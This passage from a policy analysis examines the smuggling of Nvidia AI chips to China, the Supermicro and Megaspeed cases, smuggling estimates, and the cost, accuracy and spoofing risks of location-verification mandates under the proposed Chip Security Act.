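If smugglers take only a few chips to China, a new requirement for every exporter is hard to justify, and investigators could probably handle the problem with more funding. The trade associations wanted Congress to provide that funding before considering a technical mandate. As late as October 2026, Nvidia called diversion "insignificant". Supporters of the Chip Security Act think the scale of smuggling is already clear and that inspectors cannot keep up with it.

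### Huang's change of position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he "regretfully" believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them. The hearing covered export controls and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips.

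Huang said the diversion happens after computer makers have bought the chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. That claim covers only what Nvidia thought about its customers, so it could be true however many chips reached China.

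Two days earlier, Huang had said in a statement to House investigators that he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control laws. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the Senate version left this out. After the Senate hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made its compliance clear. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. A Republican senator wants to see letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it had told Nvidia, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

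Huang's admission ends the argument over whether smuggling happens, but it does not settle how much there is.

### How many chips

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about two and a half. The median estimate is about 466,000 physical chips, which are what a location check would count. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

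Epoch AI made the estimate by combining the results of two methods. The first starts with allegations in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides it by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Nobody knows that share, so Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of about 25 per cent, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

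That one guess makes an enormous difference. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did reach China:

- If 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, the true total is about 190,000.
- If 25 per cent does, it is 600,000.
- If 10 per cent does, it is 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China (probably between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an estimate for buyers who don't use a broker. These figures come mostly from journalists who interviewed sellers. Sellers may exaggerate, or two of them may offer the same servers. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gives a median of 700,000.

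Other estimates are of a similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, so the agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks.

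Two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling that Epoch AI counted, measured by computing power. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, in which case its first method would be based on much less evidence.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain this gap well. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from customs, but an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to. The gap could also have innocent explanations, since customs agencies often record goods in transit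 differently, and not every server contains AI chips.

Much less smuggling has been traced to individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

The export controls are meant to limit China's supply of AI computing power, so smuggling's share of that supply is a better measure than its share of the world's. Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of China's computing power, and even the low end of the range would be roughly a fifth. The median is only about 3 per cent of the world's total, so Nvidia's word "insignificant" makes some sense if it refers to the company's own business. The uncertainty is a reason to be careful about how much to spend on a remedy, but even the low estimate is too large to be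 trivial.

Waiting for a better measurement would not help much, since nobody can count smuggled chips directly. A location mandate would produce some of the missing data by showing how many exported chips sellers can account for.

### The prosecutions

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that prosecutors under the second Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. One case accounts for most of that value.

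In that case, the $2.5 billion one from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, who sat on its board and was a senior vice president.
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office.
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Of the three defendants, Sun, Liaw and Chang, two worked for a server maker and none worked for Nvidia. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

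The $2.5 billion is what a South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, paid for Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, though news reports often describe the whole sum as smuggled goods. The indictment says that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a figure for only part of the trade. At least $510 million of servers were diverted in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

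The other cases are far smaller. In one of the better documented ones, involving Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China. Epoch AI also lists allegations about a company called Aperia that involve about 10,000 chips worth $250 million.

### What remains unproven about Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a news report quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs. The suspicion of large-scale diversion is based heavily on the difference of about 50,000 GPUs.

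According to the official chronology in the joint statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Huang said that same month that there was no evidence of smuggling. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

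On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, so American firms now need a licence to supply them, which Commerce will normally refuse. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Prosecutors had filed no public charges by 1 December, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026). Megaspeed says its business was lawful (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

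Nobody has publicly shown that the 50,000 GPUs went to China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not see. C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate further but weak evidence of where the chips are.

Huang has become more cautious about Megaspeed. Hanson notes that in the statement of 1 December Huang said Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", while in the Senate version he said only that he did not believe it was doing so. His supply-chain explanation also fits Megaspeed less well than it fits Supermicro, because reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia supplied Megaspeed directly as well as through a server maker.

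### What inspectors can achieve

BIS has to police every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to chemicals, with several hundred employees. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024. Company-1 alone spent about 13 times as much on servers. Transformer's claim that the bureau's limited resources have made a crackdown on smuggling "almost impossible" is too strong, given the prosecutions since. But those prosecutions tend to come late. Company-1 began buying in 2024, and the charges came in March 2026.

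Prosecutors can reconstruct years of past shipments once they catch a repeat offender, but they cannot easily bring the chips back. The threat of punishment can still deter other smugglers. Liaw and Chang face up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge, and Commerce says it has raised monetary penalties across all its export cases eighteen-fold since the Biden administration.

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. In the Supermicro case, smugglers allegedly relabelled their dummy servers for such a check in December 2025. The same trick can fool sellers who make their own visits. Supermicro's auditors saw dummies in August 2025, when Company-1 allegedly had thousands of them on display.

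Supermicro's compliance team was suspicious enough to hold some shipments and start audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it bought.

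The auditors could have known about the labels from a report published in December 2024, eight months before the August audit. Smugglers were copying the serial numbers of Supermicro servers and sticking them on other machines before inspections, according to the report, which the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited in 2025 testimony to the House science committee.

Some of these failures would be easy to fix. An inspector who switched on a few servers at random would have exposed the dummies in minutes. More money would let BIS make more visits with less warning, so the associations' request for funding is sensible whether or not the bill passes. But even a well-run inspection covers only one day, and BIS needs cooperation from the host country, which it had in Singapore but may not get everywhere.

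Sellers have more staff near their customers than BIS does, and a large order can justify a visit. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, a broker was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, and the order was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the 2,400 chips linked to that broker as diverted.

Location checks and better-funded enforcement would each make the other more useful, though the associations treat them as alternatives. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown centre, concludes that location checks would generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, despite significant shortcomings. It recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up the leads. The pings would help a small agency decide which warehouses to visit. But a mandate would achieve little if BIS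 received thousands of reports and had nobody to read them.

### Whether a location check would have caught them earlier

If the law had required every exported server to answer a ping within 90 days of delivery, the pings could not have placed the real servers in the Supermicro case in South-East Asia. Any servers that Company-1 received in 2024 and sent on to China would have missed the deadline by the end of March 2025, weeks before the alleged $510 million of diversions began. When Supermicro's auditors arrived in August, the company would also have had strong evidence that the dummies were not the real servers.

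It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the warning. Company-1 could have said it was still waiting for data-centre space, and the false leases would have supported that story for a while. If the warning had gone only to Supermicro, the executives who allegedly got shipments released could have explained it away. The check would therefore have worked much better if the results had also gone to BIS, an option the bill leaves to Commerce.

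Megaspeed is different because Commerce already suspected the company in 2024 and needed to know where the GPUs were, not whether to investigate. Regular location checks could have shown within weeks whether the missing 50,000 were running at another permitted site, which would have cleared Megaspeed of the most serious suspicion, or had stopped responding. If they had stopped responding, investigators would at least have known which serial numbers to look for. Two years after the investigation began, the public still cannot tell what happened to the GPUs.

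A mandate would do less to stop small purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, hidden inside larger contracts. If a few dozen chips from several sellers did not report their location, they would look much like chips that had broken or that nobody had plugged in, and BIS would have little reason to investigate them while another buyer had thousands missing.

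## Whether location checks work and what they cost

SIA calls location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", which is only partly true. A ping can show that a chip is outside China, and the basic system would probably cost a few dollars a year per chip if millions of chips used it. However, it is hard to find a large published trial in which people tried to fool the check.

The fullest public assessment is a September 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They concluded that the United States could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", though they thought the shortcomings had received too little attention.

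### The methods CSET compared

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team reviewed five kinds of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of several of the same methods. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has promoted location checks since 2024.

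| Method | What happens | Meets CSET's four criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks serial numbers | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | No | High |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches the site by video | No | Medium |
| Inventory software | Software lists the chips a company holds | No | Not rated |
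| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Satellite signals give the chip's position | No | Not rated |
| Network mapping | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No | Not rated |
| Ping | Reply times limit the chip's distance from a server | Yes | High |

The two teams disagree about mail-in inspections. CSET considers them not secure enough, while Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They accept that embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

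BIS could expose a large theft by asking a company to send in a few randomly chosen chips. If a share *f* of the company's chips is missing, the chance that *n* random requests pick at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Roughly 37 per cent of the GPUs that Megaspeed imported were unaccounted for, so five requests would have had about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. If the chips were in storage, Megaspeed could have sent in the ones BIS asked for and removed some of the suspicion.

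Sending in a chip would interrupt the customer's work, but probably not by much, because technicians already know how to swap chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about five a year (0.45 per cent) because of faults.

CSET prefers a central ping system but would let companies choose their own method at first. BIS could later require whichever worked best. That would produce the real-world evidence the trade associations asked for in 2025, but companies would already be legally required to use some kind of check during the test.

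### How closely a ping can place a chip

According to Voltgrid News, CSET says pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. They therefore cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Confirming that a chip is within 32 km of a landmark server requires a reply within 0.32 milliseconds, so the server has to be very close.

An export check rarely needs such precision. A server in Singapore can rule out China as a chip's location if the reply arrives in less than about 20 milliseconds. Taiwan is harder because the strait between it and the mainland is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A server on Taiwan's coast would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

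The published measurements are encouraging but don't amount to a full trial. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. In research on ordinary computers, Kohls and colleagues (2022) estimated locations with a median error of less than 100 km. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but the median doesn't show how large the worst errors were.

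*AI compute governance*, an online tutorial, illustrates how much the network affects distance estimates based on reply times. In September 2024, its author pinged Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud servers from British Columbia, and Amazon's replied several times faster. The distance calculated from Microsoft's replies was long enough to cross the Pacific. The tutorial's formula doubles every distance because it uses the whole round-trip time instead of half, but correcting it would still leave a gap between the two companies.

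Location checks are also less new than SIA suggests. TrendForce, citing Reuters, says Google already tracks its own AI chips' locations for security reasons. But those chips are in Google's own data centres, where it has little reason to worry about the owner cheating.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a larger test, with more than 100,000 GPUs enrolled, but Nvidia does not appear to have published how often the software misidentifies the country a chip is in. Congress would learn more from that error rate than from another small prototype.

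Estimates of how long a working system would take vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but allows two to four years for it. Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it could be quick because the chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to update the firmware. Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence five months after announcing it, which supports the shorter estimate for a basic check, though a tamper-resistant one could take longer.

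### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement the bill's safeguards. According to Newsroom America, that goes further than anything the company had said in public. But the account, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, comes from one lawmaker, a leading sponsor of the bill. Nvidia has not confirmed it or put it in writing.

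It is also unclear which kind of location check Nvidia's representatives thought they could do. The bill allows audits and company attestations as well as pings, and some of these are easy. Even if they meant pings, a check that works for honest customers is much easier to build than one that smugglers can't fool.

Nvidia could believe location checks were possible and still oppose a mandate. It might not want legal responsibility for machines it no longer owns, or a government department deciding what its firmware must do. Bot Mutiny reports that Foster said he did not ask why the company wasn't adopting the tools voluntarily.

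The account also doesn't show that Nvidia lied when it said publicly that it could not track chips after selling them. That could have been true if no software was installed at the customer's site. Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, but chips can contain that technology without anyone using it to locate them.

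Eighteen days after the magazine published Foster's account, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its location software. The announcement is better evidence of what Nvidia can do than one person's memory of a conversation.

### What it means when a chip stops answering

A smuggler can leave a chip disconnected, so often the only sign of smuggling will be a missing reply to the check. BIS would then have to work out which missing replies indicated smuggling.

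The supercomputing centre's replacement rate gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Among 100,000 honestly used chips, about 450 a year would stop answering for good because of faults. Suppose smugglers also took some chips from the same region:

- If they took 2,000, about 82 per cent of the silent chips would be smuggled.
- If they took 50, only 10 per cent would be.

The real number of false alarms would be higher, since honest customers also store chips, move them and lose their network connections. But faults tend to occur a few at a time across many customers, while a large diversion could cause hundreds of chips at one company to stop responding within days. BIS could therefore learn more from the pattern of missing responses than from any single chip.

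Pings also give no information about a chip while it is in a lorry or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A deadline for the first reply after delivery would limit this gap, but the chips could be in China by the time the deadline passed.

AI Frontiers nevertheless argues that even an imperfect check would be worth having because an early signal would let BIS act faster.

### Smugglers who try to fool the check

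It is much harder for a smuggler to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia than to let it stop responding to checks. The check relies on a secret key inside the chip, trustworthy software and trustworthy landmark servers, and an attacker with enough money might compromise any of them.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by a "fingerprint" of measurable differences in its hardware, which involves no stored secret to steal. In small tests, their prototype recognised the same GPU again with 100 per cent accuracy at best. Such tests cannot show how often two chips among millions would look alike, or whether a fingerprint would stay the same as the chip aged.

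Avellar and Grunewald warn that attackers might also manipulate network delays or take over a landmark server. Unusually fast connections can mislead a system that estimates a chip's location from typical delays, but they are less of a threat to one that calculates only the chip's greatest possible distance from a server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A compromised landmark server is more serious because it could report false times. Using several independently controlled servers would help, as would placing more of them near countries with a high risk of diversion.

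CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's current arrangement doesn't meet this standard, because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service that checks them. CSET would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could claim that the next one was responsible.

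The cost per chip of an attack probably matters more than whether one is possible. If a smuggler had to open and alter every chip, moving 10,000 of them would take a lot of skilled work, and some chips would break. If one software flaw could be used to bypass the location check on all of them, the cost per chip would be close to zero until Nvidia fixed it. No published trial shows which case is more realistic, and this gap is the strongest part of SIA's complaint that the technology is untested.

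CSIS faults an earlier draft of the bill for not explaining how companies would verify a chip's location if attackers broke into its secure hardware, or what would happen to customers who faked the signal. The June 2026 draft partly addresses the second point by letting Commerce require reports of tampering. It still doesn't specify how a chipmaker should restore trust in chips whose keys have leaked, so Commerce would have to cover that in its rule.

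### Offline sites, older chips and rented chips

An isolated data centre would need inspections, but smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at the dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives against a list submitted in advance. They say the strongest test would be to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its own key. An inspector could do this without connecting the site to the internet.

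Video visits would be cheaper, but a company could stage them or replace the footage with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack, which makes a fake harder to prepare. They still rate video below an in-person visit.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems repeatedly check that they are still together. These checks would detect the removal of one system but wouldn't show where the group is. This might suit an offline site if an auditor could later collect the records, although the checks wouldn't detect a smuggler moving the whole group together.

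A mandate would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already delivered abroad. The H100 prototype suggests that at least one older generation could answer pings after an update, even though Nvidia does not offer attestation for those chips in Fleet Intelligence. But the owner has to install the update, and a Chinese laboratory with smuggled H100s has no reason to do so.

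A ping cannot detect remote rental, so Avellar and Grunewald propose separate checks on who cloud customers are and audits of how much computing power each provider has supplied to them. They rate both measures as moderately effective.

### The cost per chip

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and of running a landmark network at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They take both figures from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from Grunewald's own institute, IAPS. The figures are rough and come from supporters of location verification.

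The cost per chip depends on how many chips share the system. This table counts the full $1 million for firmware in the first year:

| Exported chips in the system | Lowest first-year cost per chip | Highest first-year cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $350 | $1,350 |
| 100,000 | $35 | $135 |
| 1 million | $3.50 | $13.50 |
| 3.5 million | $1 | $3.86 |

The last row assumes that about a quarter of the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips that Nvidia expected to have sold by the end of 2026 are abroad. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A cost of $3.86 is about 0.013 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip, and a cost ten times as high would still be only about 0.13 per cent.

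The first row is more worrying for a small chipmaker. A company that exported 10,000 chips and had to build everything itself could pay more than $1,000 per chip in the first year. This somewhat supports the idea that a check could be easy for Nvidia but difficult for another SIA member. A shared network, such as the one CSET proposes, would remove most of that disadvantage.

These estimates leave out the staff time needed to investigate missing replies. If one per cent of 3.5 million chips failed to reply each month, and each failure took an hour of staff time at $100, the investigations would cost $42 million a year, or $12 per chip. That is more than three times the highest estimate for the landmark network. Software that cut the failures to a tenth would save about $38 million a year. The number of false alarms could therefore affect the bill's cost more than the price of the servers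 does.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips worldwide in real time would require "vast infrastructure" and reliable international cooperation. That might be true of a system that followed every chip continuously, but the bill doesn't require one. A daily or monthly ping would need far less infrastructure, though inspectors would still depend on foreign governments to let them in.

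A better estimate from Nvidia, AMD or the trade associations is hard to find, even though chipmakers know best what it costs to update their own firmware. Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away, which suggests that running it costs little compared with the profit on a chip. But Nvidia may also offer it free to attract customers, so the price is only a rough indication of the cost.

### Who would pay

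Chipmakers would pay to write and maintain the firmware. Avellar and Grunewald also expect them to set up the landmark servers. CSET would give that job to a third party, which would presumably charge fees or need public money. Server makers would have to distribute updates, keep better records of their resellers and help customers whose machines failed the check.

Customers would install the software, keep it running and explain missing replies. This would add little work for a large cloud company with its own security staff, but a university with one rack of GPUs might have nobody assigned to do it. Customers with offline sites would also have to admit inspectors, and sellers could raise prices to cover some of their own costs.

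BIS would have to write the rule, read the reports and send people to investigate. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, more than twice what it received in fiscal 2024. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap between the bureau's resources and its duties, so they want companies and accredited auditors to do much of the checking.

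### Whether the checks are worth the money

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, Feldgoise told Tavenner. One reason is that every extra inspection requires another journey, while the same landmark servers can check thousands more chips at little extra cost. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the pings.

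The result is strong evidence for choosing pings over a large programme of inspections. It doesn't show that either is worth paying for, because the better-value method could still find too few chips. A simulation's results also depend on assumptions about smugglers, who might change their behaviour once the checks began.

The cost per chip kept out of China depends heavily on that behaviour, as a rough calculation shows. If the whole system cost $60 million a year, including staff, and kept 10,000 chips a year out of China, it would cost $6,000 per chip, well below a chip's price. To do that, it would need to stop only 4 or 5 per cent of the smuggling in recent estimates. If it stopped 500 chips a year, the cost would be $120,000 per chip.

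Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter. Commerce could at least count how many of the chips that don't respond to the checks are later found by investigators in China, and how many have only broken down. The bill already requires yearly assessments from the second year after it becomes law, so Congress could ask that they include both counts.

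## Whether a mandate would drive away foreign customers

Lost sales could cost American chipmakers far more than running location checks. The checks might cost tens of millions of dollars a year, while Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026. The industry's argument has three steps:

1. Foreign buyers would come to see American AI chips as products that Washington watches.
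2. Some of them would switch to other suppliers, such as Huawei.
3. American companies would then have less money for research, and the United States would have less influence over the AI systems that other countries build.

Mike Flynn of ITI made most of this argument in March 2026. He predicted that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free", according to DQIndia. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to benefit too, by presenting themselves as neutral. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees worries about backdoors and tracking as the same problem, a lack of trust among overseas customers that could reduce its market share.

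Flynn cites friendly countries that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives, have banned government use of certain American products, or are telling American vendors not to apply for contracts. These moves happened without a chip mandate, so they suggest that some buyers are already suspicious, but not that location checks would make them leave.

CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, saying that European and Asian firms sold alternatives on privacy grounds while American companies lost business. But American export rules at the time made it hard to sell other strong encryption abroad, so foreign firms would have had an advantage even if nobody had distrusted Clipper.

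### The summons over the H20

The best evidence that tracking proposals can hurt sales comes from China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American controls on exports to China. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for it "for the indefinite future", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. The Trump administration reversed the decision in mid-July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

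On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. The statement also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chip-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

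According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". David Reber repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later.

The regulator's claim about tracking had some basis. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, on which researchers have run a prototype location check. But the prototype doesn't show that anyone was tracking H20s, and no public evidence supports the claim about remote shutdown. Reuters pointed out that none of the American proposals had yet become a formal rule.

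Chinese authorities also sent companies notices that summer discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

### Why Nvidia's Chinese sales collapsed

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the April restriction began (Nvidia, 2025), partly because customers were stockpiling. The US government began granting licences in August, but by late October Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under those licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). That is about 1 per cent of the earlier quarter's sales.

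The more powerful H200 sold little better. Washington began licensing small quantities for China in February 2026. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia said it had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed, and that these shipments made up less than 1 per cent of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue. That works out at less than $1 billion. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

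At least four things contributed to the collapse:

| Cause | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|
| The American export restriction of April 2025 | Nvidia lost $2.5 billion of sales in one quarter and expected to lose $8 billion in the next |
| American licence terms | H200s must pass through the United States for inspection and incur a 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia has had to absorb |
| Suspicion about tracking | Nvidia says it discouraged customers, but gives no figure |
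| Beijing's support for Chinese chips | The Chinese government restricted sales that Washington had licensed and encouraged companies to buy from domestic suppliers |

Taipei Times (2025) reported the $2.5 billion and $8 billion figures in May, before the summons, so suspicion about tracking cannot explain them. The licence terms probably weren't the main obstacle to H200 sales either, since Nvidia could not sell even the quantity it was allowed to ship. Nvidia blames the Chinese government's restrictions.

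Beijing's suspicion of American tracking is harder to separate from its wish to promote Chinese chips. The stronger guidance on government work fits a real security concern, because a country that only wanted to help Huawei would have less reason to single out sensitive uses. But Beijing also had reason to look for leverage, since the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm (Chen 2025, *For Nvidia*).

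Beijing's later actions suggest that tracking was not its main concern. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them the weaker products that American export controls required. Nvidia says the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of the company's data-centre products in general, including any designed specially for China.

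Many Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. In November 2026 the AI developer Moonshot was in talks to rent more than 8,000 Blackwell GPUs from European neoclouds, according to a CNBC report summarised in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026). Smugglers have also found buyers for hundreds of thousands of chips. These companies would have been less eager to get the chips if they feared American surveillance as much as the regulator said they should.

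Nvidia told investors that even draft bills had hurt its business, and the summons supports that claim. The proposals gave Beijing a public reason to question the H20, but Beijing would probably have restricted Nvidia's sales anyway. China is also an unusual case, because the mandate is meant to keep restricted chips out of the country. Most customers who would have to accept location checks are in other countries.

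### Estimates of the lost revenue

Public estimates of how much revenue a location mandate would cost chipmakers are hard to find. The figure most likely to be mistaken for one is Jensen Huang's August 2025 suggestion that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year. Huang said this depended on Nvidia being able to serve the market with competitive products (Fortune, 2025). Washington would therefore have to allow better chips, and Beijing would have to let companies buy them. The figure estimates what Nvidia could gain if both governments relented, rather than the revenue it would lose if it had to verify the location of chips in countries such as Malaysia.

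Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses outside the largest cloud companies came to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or $190 billion a year at that rate. As a rough estimate, if half of those sales are abroad and a mandate drove away 1 per cent of the foreign half, Nvidia would lose $950 million of revenue a year and, at its margin of about 75 per cent, roughly $710 million of gross profit. That is about 12 times a $60 million annual bill for running a checking system.

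How much a mandate would cost Nvidia depends partly on the state of the market. If customers left during a shortage, Nvidia would lose much less than it would during a slump, because other customers would be waiting for the same chips.

Losing foreign sales does not appear to have reduced Nvidia's research so far. Although the company has been almost shut out of China's data-centre market, its quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion in a year. In the later quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses. A shortage of money is clearly not limiting its research at present, though a smaller chipmaker with thinner profits might have to cut back.

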